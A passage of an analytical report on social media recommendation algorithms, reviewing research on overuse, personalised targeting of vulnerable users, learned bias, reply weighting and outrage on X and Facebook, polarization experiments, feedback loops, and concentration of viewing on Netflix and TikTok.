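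It would be odd to pay for a limit on your own use unless you expected to have trouble stopping without it. Allcott and colleagues combined these results with a second treatment, which measured habit formation, and estimated that people would use social media 31% less, or 48 minutes less a day, if they had no self-control problems.

In the worked example from their economic model, which differs from the two-system model, unwanted items make up 31% of a session when p is about 0.69. At that point, the user has lost 45% of the value the feed could have provided.

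The estimate may be too high or too low. The participants volunteered, and the researchers helped them set their limits, which probably made the limits more effective. But reweighting the sample to match the US population raised the estimate, and the experiment took place before short videos came to dominate many feeds. Overuse doesn't mean that people would be better off without the apps. Allcott and colleagues put the loss from self-control problems at roughly $20 billion a year across American users, while estimates of the value that people get from a single platform range from $50 billion to over $300 billion.

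The bigger problem for a report on curation algorithms is that the experiment didn't vary the ranking. The 31% includes time spent answering friends and searching in a browser, so it doesn't measure how much the ordering of posts contributed. The K.G.M. v. Meta decision of March 2026 doesn't establish this either, because it found Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms, which concerns what people at the companies did rather than what an algorithm learned.

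### Content matched to a personal weakness

People differ in what they can't resist. Kleinberg and colleagues remark that some party guests have trouble resisting nuts and others don't. A host has to put out the same snacks for everyone, but a personalised feed can show each user the content that user finds hard to resist.

If 2% of users would watch a betting video to the end, but 40% of people trying to give up gambling would, an algorithm that gave everyone the same feed would rank it low. One that predicts each person's response would put it near the top for the people it is most likely to hurt. It wouldn't need data on who had a gambling problem, because it could predict their response from their earlier viewing of similar videos. The same could happen to a teenager who lingers on pictures of very thin bodies, or to someone in distress who watches videos about self-harm to the end. The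 algorithm can't tell from viewing time alone whether the viewer was fascinated, comforted or upset. Rules against harmful content may not help much, since diet and betting tips often don't break them.

Averages can hide this kind of harm. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of Allcott and colleagues' participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. That 13% must therefore have accounted for at least a quarter of the unwanted time. If a company judges a new algorithm by total minutes, a small group like this can decide the result, even if the change does little for everyone else.

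But the experiment recorded how long people spent in each app, not which posts they saw, so its evidence of unwanted use doesn't show exposure to dangerous material. Its participants were adults with an average age of 34. Reducing their use slightly improved their overall well-being, mostly through better concentration, and had no significant effect on depression or anxiety. So neither this experiment nor the two-system model raises the claim about body image, self-harm or gambling above the lowest level of evidence, which is that an incentive exists in theory.

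An audit could test the claim by comparing the share of such content in vulnerable users' feeds with the share in other users' feeds. It would have to account for the vulnerable users' searches and the accounts they followed, and track whether that share grew after a user lingered on a few such posts.

### Rushed choices and the algorithms trained on them

If feeds learn from impulse, an algorithm trained on hasty behaviour should differ from one trained on careful behaviour. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) tested this by looking at prejudice, because snap decisions tend to be more prejudiced than slow ones. Participants chose four films from recommendations by strangers. The reviews were real, but the researchers randomly attached names that suggested the recommender's race and gender. Some participants had 5 minutes and a clock counting down in milliseconds,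 while others had 15 minutes and a message saying this was plenty.

The first experiment had 981 participants. Those with plenty of time were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender belonged to their own group, and those in a hurry were 3.1 points more likely. Agan and colleagues then trained one ranking algorithm on the rushed choices and another on the unhurried ones, and tested both on the same held-out users. The algorithm trained on rushed choices ranked films recommended by the user's own group 2.7 places higher than other films, compared with about 1 place higher for the algorithm trained on unhurried choices.

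In a second experiment, with 753 white men, the algorithm trained on rushed choices again favoured the user's own group more, by 3.3 places compared with 1.9 for the algorithm trained on unhurried choices. This is weaker support than it first appears, because the choices themselves showed no significant favouritism in either condition, and the estimate was slightly larger for the men who weren't in a hurry. Agan and colleagues explain that an algorithm averages over many choices and so can reveal a bias too small to detect in the raw data. That could explain why both algorithms were biased, but not why the one trained on rushed choices was more biased, since those choices showed, if anything, slightly less favouritism.

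Agan and colleagues also audited Facebook. They compared News Feed, where people scroll and react quickly, with People You May Know, which suggests new friends. In a separate survey of 300 people, respondents said they deliberated more when adding friends than when reacting to posts, on all nine measures. For the audit, 662 American users shared their screens over Zoom and looked at the first 60 items in their feeds. They rated the posts that came from people, from "can skip" to "definitely want to see". These ratings are stated preferences, meaning what users say they want when asked.

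News Feed tended to rank posts higher the more users wanted to see them, but it ranked posts by friends of the user's own race above equally wanted posts by other friends. Own-race friends' posts in the least wanted quarter ranked nearly as high as other friends' posts in the next quarter up. Agan and colleagues found no detectable bias in the friend suggestions, which 436 of the users also went through. They found the same contrast between the two features in India, where they studied Hindu and Muslim users.

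This is what one would expect if News Feed had learned from users' reflexes. But the evidence is a pattern in an audit, and the two Facebook algorithms differ in many other ways, as Agan and colleagues acknowledge. For instance, News Feed might favour close friends, who are often of the same race, and a user's rating of a single post may not capture how much they care about the person who wrote it. The film experiment isolates the effect of haste far better, but it used a small algorithm built for the purpose. Together, the two studies make it likely that feeds trained on behaviour pick up some impulses that users wouldn't endorse, but they don't establish how much of a feed results from those impulses.

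### Whether users can retrain the feed

A defender of engagement ranking could reply that if the algorithm learns from clicks, users who dislike their feeds should stop clicking on content they don't want recommended. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out when this would be worth the effort.

In Shirali's model, system 2 decides whether to engage with a recommendation, and system 1 decides how long the engagement lasts. Each user commits to a rule about what to engage with, and the algorithm then chooses the recommendations that produce the most engagement under those rules. One of Shirali's examples is a listener who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. Suppose she listens to the singer for 20 minutes at a time and to calm music for 10. If she always accepts the singer, the algorithm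 gets the most engagement by recommending nothing else. She has to refuse the singer more than half the time for calm music to produce more engagement.

Refusing has a cost, because she does enjoy the singer. Say a run of calm music is worth 10 to her and a run of the singer 8. If most other listeners prefer the singer, the algorithm will start with the singer. If she refuses once, she gets nothing for that turn and 10 for every turn afterwards. Over n turns she gets 10(n − 1) by refusing and 8n by giving in, so refusing pays only if she is looking more than five turns ahead. In general, with r_b as the value of the better item and r_a as that of the tempting one, her horizon has to be longer than

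r_b / (r_b − r_a)

A listener with a shorter horizon accepts the singer every time, and the algorithm trains her. The threshold rises to ten turns if the singer is worth 9, and falls to 1.25 if the singer is worth 2. Retraining the algorithm therefore takes the most patience when the two options are almost equally good, which is also when she loses the least per turn by giving up.

This is easier when people can signal that they aren't interested, even if doing so is a slight nuisance. If the listener can press a button at a cost of 1, the five-turn threshold falls to 3.5. X's "not interested" option is one such signal.

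The real burden is probably heavier than the five turns in this example. A single refusal is enough here because the algorithm already has the rule that each type of user follows, whereas a real algorithm would have to infer it from noisy behaviour. A turn also covers everything the user consumes before system 2 can decide again, which could be an entire evening on a feed that plays the next video automatically. The model also gives system 2 full control over whether to start, and a compulsive user more or less lacks that control.

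People do at least try to influence what algorithms recommend to them. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues built a music player and analysed the behaviour of 657 people over two five-minute sessions. At the start, they told half the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and gave the rest no such information. In fact, the player chose every song in these sessions at random.

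Participants who had heard about likes and dislikes rated 11.7 songs on average, while those who had heard about listening time rated 6.4. The second group also rated fewer songs than people who had heard nothing, although their instructions never mentioned ratings, so they weren't just doing what the researchers seemed to want. Participants who expected recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than those who didn't, and skipped 3 more within the first five seconds. Those expecting recommendations appear to have given up some listening to train the algorithm faster.

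One result fits this account less well. If people were steering the algorithm, information about what it tracked should have mattered more to those who expected recommendations, but Cen and colleagues found no strong evidence that it did. They suggest that people already have a general belief that likes count most.

Afterwards, the researchers asked whether participants ever "talk" to their algorithms or hide things from them. About 47% described doing so on real services, but this figure is unreliable because ChatGPT classified the answers in ten separate sessions, and the share had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. One person gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, to get more punk. Others kept several YouTube accounts, browsed privately, or avoided liking songs they enjoyed in case their feed filled up with similar ones.

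Because the songs were random, the experiment couldn't test whether users' attempts to steer an algorithm improve their feeds. Cen and colleagues point out that these attempts could mislead the company. If a new algorithm makes recommendations worse, users might press "like" more often on the few good ones to steer it back. An A/B test would then show more engagement with the new version, and the company might keep it.

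## Showing posts that provoke anger and argument

X's published ranker gives an angry reply as much weight as a friendly one. People who reply to a post to say that it's wrong therefore often lead the algorithm to show them more of what they dislike. Unlike a music fan who presses "like" to get more punk, they may not realise they are influencing what they see.

### From an objection to a recommendation

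Suppose a user sees a post by a senator she can't stand and replies that he is lying. X adds the reply to her recent history, which the ranking model uses as input the next time she opens the app. The model then predicts she is more likely to reply to the senator's other posts, and to posts by people like him, so those posts move up her feed. She replies to a few, and each reply makes the pattern in her history clearer. Retraining can then lead the model to make similar predictions for users with similar histories.

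A short-horizon algorithm can learn to show posts that provoke anger and argument, because it only has to predict which post the user will reply to next. The user could see fewer of these posts by marking them "not interested" or muting an account that angers them, such as a senator's, but people in the middle of an argument may not want to leave it.

Replies can shape a feed on X even though they are rare, because X weights them heavily. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, found that replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement they recorded on X. If, for simplicity, all the other engagement were likes, 1,000 actions would include 68 replies and 932 likes. At X's 2023 weights of 13.5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like, the replies would contribute 918 points and the likes 466, so replies would supply about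 two-thirds of the total. At the August 2026 reply weight of 5, they would still supply 42%. These are averages, and replies would count for far more in the feed of someone who often argues than in the feed of someone who only likes posts.

People who complain about ragebait (posts that make people angry enough to respond) usually claim that feeds amplify it, that users would rather not see it, and that seeing it changes people's attitudes to their opponents. Each claim needs its own evidence, because one can be true without the others. A feed could amplify angry posts that its readers enjoy, and people can resent a post without changing their attitudes to their opponents.

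### Facebook's points for comments and anger

Facebook ran into this problem years before X published any code. In January 2018 it announced, in "Bringing People Closer Together", that its News Feed would favour posts that led to what it called "meaningful social interactions" between people. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result, but to get more out of it.

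In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal described how Facebook scored posts, using internal documents that a former employee, Frances Haugen, had copied. A like was worth one point, a reaction such as "love" or "angry" five, and a substantial comment thirty, with adjustments for how close the two people were. Before those adjustments, thirty substantial comments counted as much as 900 likes, whether the commenters were congratulating the author or shouting at each other. The Washington Post reported a month later that Facebook had been counting each reaction as five likes since 2017.

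According to the two newspapers, Facebook's own staff warned that the 2018 change was having unhealthy effects on political and news content. In 2019 its data scientists found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. Facebook reduced the weight of the angry reaction in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. The Washington Post reported that users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing material, and that their activity on the site didn't fall.

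The company answered that a ranking change wasn't the source of the world's divisions, and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. This answers the claim about attitudes but not the narrower claim that the weights amplified angry posts. Facebook's decision to stop rewarding the angry reaction suggests its staff took that narrower claim seriously.

Research from outside the company also supports this. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, found that posts about the political out-group (the other side) were particularly effective at drawing comments and reactions. The "angry" reaction was the most popular one across their studies. They conclude that the 2018 change may have helped to promote hostile posts, but they did not test this directly, because they measured how much engagement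 posts received and not how Facebook ranked them.

### Values and replies on X

Epstein and colleagues tested whether X promotes posts that reflect what its users care about. In September and October 2024, 715 American users installed a browser extension that recorded their "For You" feed and their "Following" feed, which contains posts from accounts they follow. The researchers matched the sample to quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. They described each user's values with a standard list of 19, including tradition, caring and societal security, and used a language model trained on human ratings to score how strongly each post expressed the same values. This let them estimate which values made a post from a followed account more likely to reach the "For You" feed.

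X favoured posts that expressed rule conformity, societal security and tradition, and held back posts that expressed caring, dependability and concern for nature. Epstein and colleagues compared each user's ranking of values with the ranking in the posts, on a scale from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). Posts from the accounts people followed scored 0.30, while the values X amplified scored −0.15. People had chosen accounts that matched their values fairly well, but X tended to promote the posts from those accounts that matched less well.

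| Match with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values X amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Epstein and colleagues base their explanation on how replies differ from likes and reposts. Democrats on X see many posts that clash with their values and reply to object. The algorithm weights replies heavily, so it learns to show them more such posts. Republicans reply to posts that fit their values a little better, so the same process affects their feeds less. A preregistered replication again found a large gap between the parties, with −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans.

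The study is observational. Nobody changed the reply weight, or stopped some users from replying, to see what happened to their feeds, and Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs a causal test. The data also include very few replies. The researchers recorded 961 usable acts of engagement from 149 people, so if 6.8% of those were replies, the bottom row of the table is based on about 65 of them.

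The results could also arise without a feedback loop in which each user's objections bring them more posts they object to. The amplification figures appear to describe what X promotes across all users, which the researchers then compared with each person's values. If so, X could be promoting the same mixture of posts to everyone, and that mixture could suit Republicans better. Epstein himself told 404 Media (*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026) that the party gap might come from X having more right-wing content, or from Democrats engaging more with posts they disagree with.

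An older audit found something close to the opposite for left-wing users. In *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (2023), Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi report that Twitter amplified posts by far-left accounts by about 22% for far-left participants who followed them. The estimate for right-leaning accounts was about −11%, but this group had only 51 participants, so the true figure could easily be zero. Both findings can be true, because the audit sorted posts by the author's politics, whereas Epstein and colleagues sorted them by content, and Twitter changed a good deal between the two studies.

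Some of the publicity went further than the paper. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) states that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. In the paper's figures, likes and reposts, which made up more than nine-tenths of engagement, went to posts that fitted people's values. The study also did not measure anger. A post praising tradition may clash with a reader's values without annoying them, so calling the amplified posts "ragebait" is an interpretation.

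The best support for the mechanism came from Nikita Bier, by then X's former head of product. On 18 August 2026 he responded to the coverage by saying that the algorithm's preference for replies was "no longer true". He said X had known that angry replies were causing people to see more of the same content. He wrote that in July X had given the reply prediction a 15-fold boost for posts by friends, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. Such a boost moves friends' posts above a hostile stranger's post without lowering the stranger's score.

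Bier had run the product, so his account of what went wrong deserves some weight. His claim to have fixed it is harder to assess. In the remarks 404 Media quotes, he doesn't explain how X measured ragebait or for which users, and X didn't answer the outlet's request for comment. Neither 404 Media nor Engadget reports an independent check. Engadget's writer says their own feed suggests otherwise, but that is one person's impression. Epstein and colleagues collected their feeds in 2024, so their study can't show whether a change made in 2026 worked. Checking the figure properly would require collecting live feeds again.

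### Angrier posts, and whether users want them

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) measured anger directly. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten posts that the engagement-ranked feed would have shown each person, and the researchers also fetched the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the posts, mixed together in random order. For each post, they judged the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted Twitter to show them posts like it. If a post was political, they also judged how partisan it was, whether it was hostile to the other side, and how it made them feel about each side.

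The table gives the difference between the ranked and chronological feeds in standard deviations, which measure how much posts in the chronological feed vary. By a common rule of thumb, a difference of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Outcome | All posts | Political posts |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Partisanship | | +0.24 |
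| Hostility to the other side | | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side | | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see such posts | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The algorithm amplified anger more than any other emotion, especially in political posts. Milli and colleagues also had the language model GPT-4 label the posts, because readers might misjudge the tone of posts by their opponents. Its labels gave broadly the same results. The ranked feed left readers feeling more of all four emotions the survey covered: anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness. The researchers had predicted that it would leave them happier and less angry, since platforms test their algorithms for whether people come back.

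This is good evidence that Twitter's feed in early 2023 amplified angry and hostile posts relative to a chronological feed. It doesn't show that the algorithm favoured them because they were angry, and some of the extra anger may have come from accounts the participants didn't follow. Epstein and colleagues looked only at followed accounts, but they measured values instead of anger.

The evidence that users dislike such posts is more mixed. Participants wanted the ranked feed's posts slightly more than the chronological feed's overall, but wanted its political posts less. Twitter's internal experiments had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the site, so they seem to have done so even though they rated its political posts worse. But the dislike was modest and confined to politics. Users in the later study also didn't perceive a clash between the feed and their own values.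 When Epstein and colleagues asked them which values they thought X amplified, their answers matched their own values slightly, and considerably better than the values X actually amplified did.

Milli and colleagues also worked out what a feed based on stated preferences would have looked like. They took the roughly twenty posts each person had rated, scored them 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten, breaking ties at random. This feed contained less anger, sadness, anxiety and partisan hostility than the engagement feed, and more happiness.

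The new feed, based on what people asked for, reduced anger almost entirely by showing them fewer posts by the other side and fewer attacks on their own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. The new feed also did not improve readers' views of their opponents significantly more than the engagement feed did.

Agan and colleagues found a different pattern with race on Facebook, where ranking by engagement favoured users' own racial group more than their stated preferences did. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly a considered choice. If so, a feed that follows people's considered wishes could be more pleasant to read but show them less from the other side.

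The trade-off may be avoidable. When the researchers broke ties in favour of posts without hostility to the other side, instead of at random, the feed became much less hostile without increasing exposure to the reader's own side. The original result also came from a tiny pool of posts, about half of which Twitter had picked for engagement. Users might have welcomed civil posts from their opponents if the pool had contained more of them. Nobody used the new feed, so the study can't show whether people would have come back to it.

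Another experiment let people set up feeds according to values they chose. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports that the order of posts in these feeds had no correlation with the order in the participants' engagement feeds. That is a poor result for a system meant to infer what people want. It's weaker evidence that people dislike their engagement feeds, because they also want posts that are funny, current and about their friends, and ranking by values ignores those preferences.

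### Feelings towards the other party

Milli and colleagues asked how each post made people feel as they read it, so their study can't show whether a feed changes attitudes over time. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested this by altering real X feeds without the company's help. Their paper, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, first appeared in 2024, and Science published the final version in November 2025.

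During the 2024 US presidential campaign, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans used X through a browser extension that could reorder the "For You" feed as it loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including animosity towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship, and a post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four. Before the experiment changed their feeds, about a tenth of the posts participants saw were hostile, according to the preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*.

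After three days of ordinary use, the extension changed the feeds for a week. For one group, it pushed hostile posts far down, which cut exposure to them by 91% relative to a control group. For another, it inserted an average of about eleven hostile posts a day from other participants' feeds, which raised exposure by 23%. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds stayed in their original order.

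The day after the experiment ended, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals that only just exclude zero. In short surveys inside the feed, the shifts were slightly larger, and anger changed by about five points out of 100. The emotional effects had disappeared by the final survey.

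Piccardi and colleagues compare the shift in warmth to about three years of change in American feelings towards the other party. The comparison makes the effect seem large partly because those feelings change slowly. Most participants noticed no difference in their feeds, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The study didn't follow them any further, so the shift might have faded within days or grown if the changed feed had continued.

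The hostile posts that the extension added agreed with the participant's own politics, so the colder feelings in that group came from reading their own side's attacks on the other party, not from being provoked by opponents. The feed based on stated preferences still showed posts of this kind. If Piccardi and colleagues are right about the effect of such posts, a feed could worsen people's feelings towards the other party with posts they are glad to see.

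Experiments that replaced the whole algorithm have given conflicting results. Guess and colleagues switched Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds around the 2020 election and found no significant effect on their feelings towards the other party, but *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that turning X's algorithm on shifted some political opinions. Switching to a chronological feed changes the topics, sources and age of posts all at once, so the effects could cancel each other out. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the hostile posts, which makes their result easier to interpret, but they studied only partisans who used X in a desktop browser during an election. Findings about one platform also might not hold for another, as Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker point out in a commentary quoted in *Platform-independent experiment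 shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes* (Beckwith).

The experiment also casts doubt on the idea that engagement ranking favours hostility itself. Cutting exposure to hostile posts by 90% had no significant effect on how often people visited X, how long they stayed, or how much they liked, reposted or replied. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. These figures suggest that an algorithm trained on engagement would promote hostile posts because they are political, not because they are hostile. This is hard to reconcile with the 0.75 in Milli and colleagues' table, which compares political posts with other political posts. Angry posts may attract different responses from posts expressing these eight attitudes, or the kinds of posts the algorithm favoured may have changed between 2023 and 2024.

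The experiment may also have been too small to detect the advantage that hostile posts give a platform. A/B tests as sensitive as Kuaishou's can detect far smaller changes than a study of 1,256 people can, so a company could keep a more hostile version of its feed because of a gain in engagement too small for an outside experiment of this size to detect.

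## Repeating what already works

An algorithm can raise engagement without provoking anyone, by showing users more of whatever they responded to last time. Engineers call this exploitation. The alternative is exploration, which means showing users something they may or may not like to learn how they respond. This gives up some clicks now for information that may bring more later.

### How a greedy algorithm gets stuck

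Suppose a user clicks on 50% of posts about topic A and 45% of posts about topic B. The algorithm doesn't have these figures, so it estimates them by showing ten posts on each topic. By chance, the user clicks on four of the A posts and five of the B posts, which gives estimates of 40% for A and 50% for B.

A purely greedy algorithm always shows the topic with the higher estimate, so it now shows only B. As more responses come in, the estimate for B drifts towards its true value of 0.45, while the estimate for A stays at 0.40 because the algorithm collects no more evidence about A. As long as B's estimate stays above 0.40, the user sees no more of A, and the algorithm never learns that A was better.

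This result is fairly common. After ten showings of each topic, B is ahead about a third of the time, and if B starts with five clicks in ten showings, there is a 41% chance that its average never falls below 0.40. While the algorithm is stuck on B, the platform loses 5 clicks per hundred posts. Checking the algorithm's predictions against its results wouldn't reveal the problem, because its estimate for the topic it shows is about right.

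The simplest remedy is to choose the topic at random for one post in ten. This shows A often enough to correct the estimate of its click rate, and once the algorithm favours A, the random choices lose only a quarter of a click per hundred posts. An "upper confidence bound" algorithm explores more selectively. It adds to each topic's average a bonus that shrinks as the topic is shown more. In one standard version, if A has had 10 showings and B has had 90, the bonus is about 1.24 for A and 0.41 for B, so the algorithm shows A next. Thompson sampling randomly draws a plausible click rate for each topic, based on the record so far, and shows the topic with the highest draw.

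Exploration loses more engagement in a real feed, which has thousands of topics to try. A given user won't like most of them, so a random post usually won't engage that user.

### Narrow feeds and shared hits

An algorithm that relies on a user's own history can narrow that user's feed to fewer topics or sources, which people often call a filter bubble. If it relies on what everyone else clicked on, it can concentrate attention on a few popular items that all users see. The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of each item's share of all views. The index is 1 if one item gets every view, and 1/n if n items share the views equally.

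An algorithm can narrow each user's exposure while making views less concentrated on a few videos, or do the reverse. Suppose four users with different favourite topics watch four videos each. One algorithm shows them all the same four hits, about football, cooking, music and politics. Another shows each user four videos on their favourite topic, and no two users get the same video.

| What the algorithm shows | Topics per user | Different videos watched | HHI |
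|---|---|---|---|
| The same four hits to everyone | 4 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Only each user's favourite topic | 1 | 16 | 0.0625 |

Switching from the hits to the favourites narrows every feed from four topics to one, but cuts the concentration of views by three-quarters. Evidence that a service spreads its views over more videos therefore doesn't show that anyone's feed has become more varied.

### Degenerate feedback loops

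The user's click rates for A and B stayed fixed in the earlier example. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) analyses what happens if seeing an item also changes the user's interest in it. In the paper, μₜ(a) is the user's interest in item a after t rounds, where an item can be a single video or a whole category. The distance ‖μₜ − μ₀‖, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, measures how far all the user's interests have moved from where they started.

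The user's interests are weakly degenerate if this distance eventually exceeds any limit one might set, even if it later shrinks again. They are strongly degenerate if the distance passes every limit and stays beyond it. In symbols, with probability 1:

- weak degeneracy: lim sup ‖μₜ − μ₀‖ = ∞
- strong degeneracy: lim ‖μₜ − μ₀‖ = ∞

Jiang and colleagues give sufficient conditions for degeneracy when a user sees the same item over and over. Apart from a technical requirement, weak degeneracy needs only a threshold above which interest always has some chance of rising and below which it always has some chance of falling. This condition is very easy to meet. A user whose interest moved one step up or down on a fair coin toss would meet it, with no reinforcement at all.

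Strong degeneracy is closer to what people worry about. It follows if, in addition, each showing can change interest by only a limited amount and, on average, raises very high interest and lowers very low interest by at least some fixed amount.

Real people may not behave this way. In a simple version of the model, each showing multiplies the user's interest in an item by 1 + k. If k is 0.1, an interest of 1 grows to 2.6 after ten showings and to 117 after fifty. If k is −0.1, because the user gets bored, interest shrinks to 0.35 after ten showings and then fades towards zero. The algorithm controls how often the item appears but not whether k is positive.

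Jiang and colleagues also simulated a user who saw 5 of 100 items in each of 5,000 rounds. Clicking an item changed the user's interest in it by an amount set for each item, between −0.01 and 0.01, and ignoring it changed that interest by the same amount in the other direction. All the algorithms except random selection quickly narrowed the feed to the five items with the strongest reinforcement. An algorithm with perfect knowledge of the user's current interests pushed those interests to extremes faster than Thompson sampling or the upper confidence bound method did.

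The paper claims that interest in every item must go to an extreme under this rule. That doesn't seem right for items with a negative step, because each click on one makes the next click less likely, which violates the paper's own condition for strong degeneracy. The narrowing comes from the items with positive steps.

Adding a little randomness to the perfectly informed algorithm made the user's interests change faster, because it let the algorithm find items whose appeal grew more quickly. Only larger amounts of randomness slowed the change. Exploration helps a greedy algorithm when tastes are fixed, but when tastes respond to exposure, it can make them change faster.

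To counter the drift, Jiang and colleagues recommend that the algorithm keep exploring at random and that the pool of items keep growing, at least in proportion to time. If the pool never grows, the algorithm must show at least one item infinitely often. If it grows fast enough, the algorithm can limit how many times it shows each item. In the simulations, the upper confidence bound method stopped the drift even with slower growth, but Thompson sampling needed proportional growth. The perfectly informed algorithm kept pushing interests to extremes at every rate of growth tested.

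A video service already receives new videos constantly, but new topics arrive much more slowly. A user could watch a thousand different videos about dieting, so this remedy probably works better against repeated videos than against repeated topics.

The model also treats items as independent, so watching one football video doesn't affect interest in another. *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2022) objects that treating users and items as independent is inconsistent with collaborative filtering, the common method of recommending what similar users liked. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and add that nobody can observe a user's interests directly.

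### Training on the system's own results

A feedback loop can also cause problems when users' tastes don't change. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated 100 users with fixed tastes, each of whom consumed one item per round. They compared an algorithm that trained once with one that retrained in each of 90 rounds on everything users had done so far, including their responses to its earlier recommendations.

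Chaney and colleagues matched each user with the most similar other user, then divided the number of items both had consumed by the number at least one of them had consumed. Two users with ten items each and five in common would score 5/15, or 0.33. They then compared this score with what the same pair would have scored under ideal recommendations.

After a single training, users became slightly more alike and then returned to the ideal level of similarity. With repeated retraining, every method except random selection made users more alike than the ideal. This effect grew with each cycle, without a matching gain in the value users received. The users who got less value were generally those whose behaviour had become most like their neighbours'.

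Two of the methods made users alike to a similar degree but differed in how much they concentrated consumption. Content filtering, which matches the labels on items to a user's interests, left consumption more evenly spread than matrix factorisation, which infers hidden tastes from who consumed what.

The loop can also mislead a company that compares algorithms using its old records, because algorithms similar to the one that produced those records tend to score better on them. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that reweighting the training data to correct for earlier recommendations could both raise value and reduce similarity.

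### Popular titles on Netflix

The best evidence on concentration comes from Netflix. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) modelled how two million American subscribers chose among about 7,000 titles, then used the model to predict what would happen if Netflix replaced its recommender with a simpler one.

| Replacement | Change in engagement | Change in HHI of viewing |
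|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +37.5% |

Matrix factorisation also personalises recommendations, yet in the model it concentrates viewing nearly as much as a single list of hits does, so personalisation alone doesn't prevent concentration. Concentration seems to depend on how well the algorithm can predict who would enjoy the less popular titles.

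These figures are predictions, since no subscribers received the simpler recommendations. The researchers checked the model against an experiment with eight groups of about a million users each, in which Netflix showed some categories of title more often and others less. The predicted and measured shifts in viewing had a correlation of 0.86. But the experiment changed recommendations about as much as Netflix's routine tests do, and replacing the whole recommender would be a much bigger change.

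Zielnicki and colleagues also estimate that recommending a title to an average user roughly triples the chance that they watch it. This effect is a small part of why people watch what Netflix recommends, because the recommender mostly picks titles that suit them. Still, an algorithm that counts every play as evidence of taste will overrate the titles it already shows, which is the problem in Chaney and colleagues' simulations.

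In an experiment at Netflix, improvements to the recommender made viewing less concentrated on the most popular titles. For 60 days from February to April 2025, Netflix kept one group of subscribers on a frozen version of its recommender while another group received every update. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) compared the two groups, which totalled 8.56 million subscribers. The updates reduced the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of concentration, by 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for viewing. Views moved from the most popular 5% of titles to the next 45%, while the bottom half gained almost nothing.

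Aridor and colleagues' explanation is that a recommender suggests a hit when it has too little data to tell which less popular title a user would prefer. A better algorithm learns more from the same data, so it does this less often. The least popular titles still don't benefit, because they generate too little data.

Because Netflix assigned subscribers at random, this is strong evidence that the updates spread viewing more widely. But both groups had personalised recommendations, so the experiment doesn't show how personalisation compares with none. Subscribers in the updated group also watched 1.2% more distinct titles, but this is a poor measure of narrowing, because someone who watched 21 crime dramas instead of 20 would add to the increase. All the researchers worked for Netflix during the project. A subscription service may also behave differently from a free feed that sells advertising.

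### How much of a TikTok feed is repetition

In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) studied individual feeds using viewing histories donated by 347 TikTok users. They analysed the first 1,000 videos for each of the 220 users who had seen that many. They labelled a video as exploitation if it matched something in the user's record, for example if it shared a hashtag with one of the previous 50 videos that the user had liked or watched to the end. They labelled all other videos as exploration.

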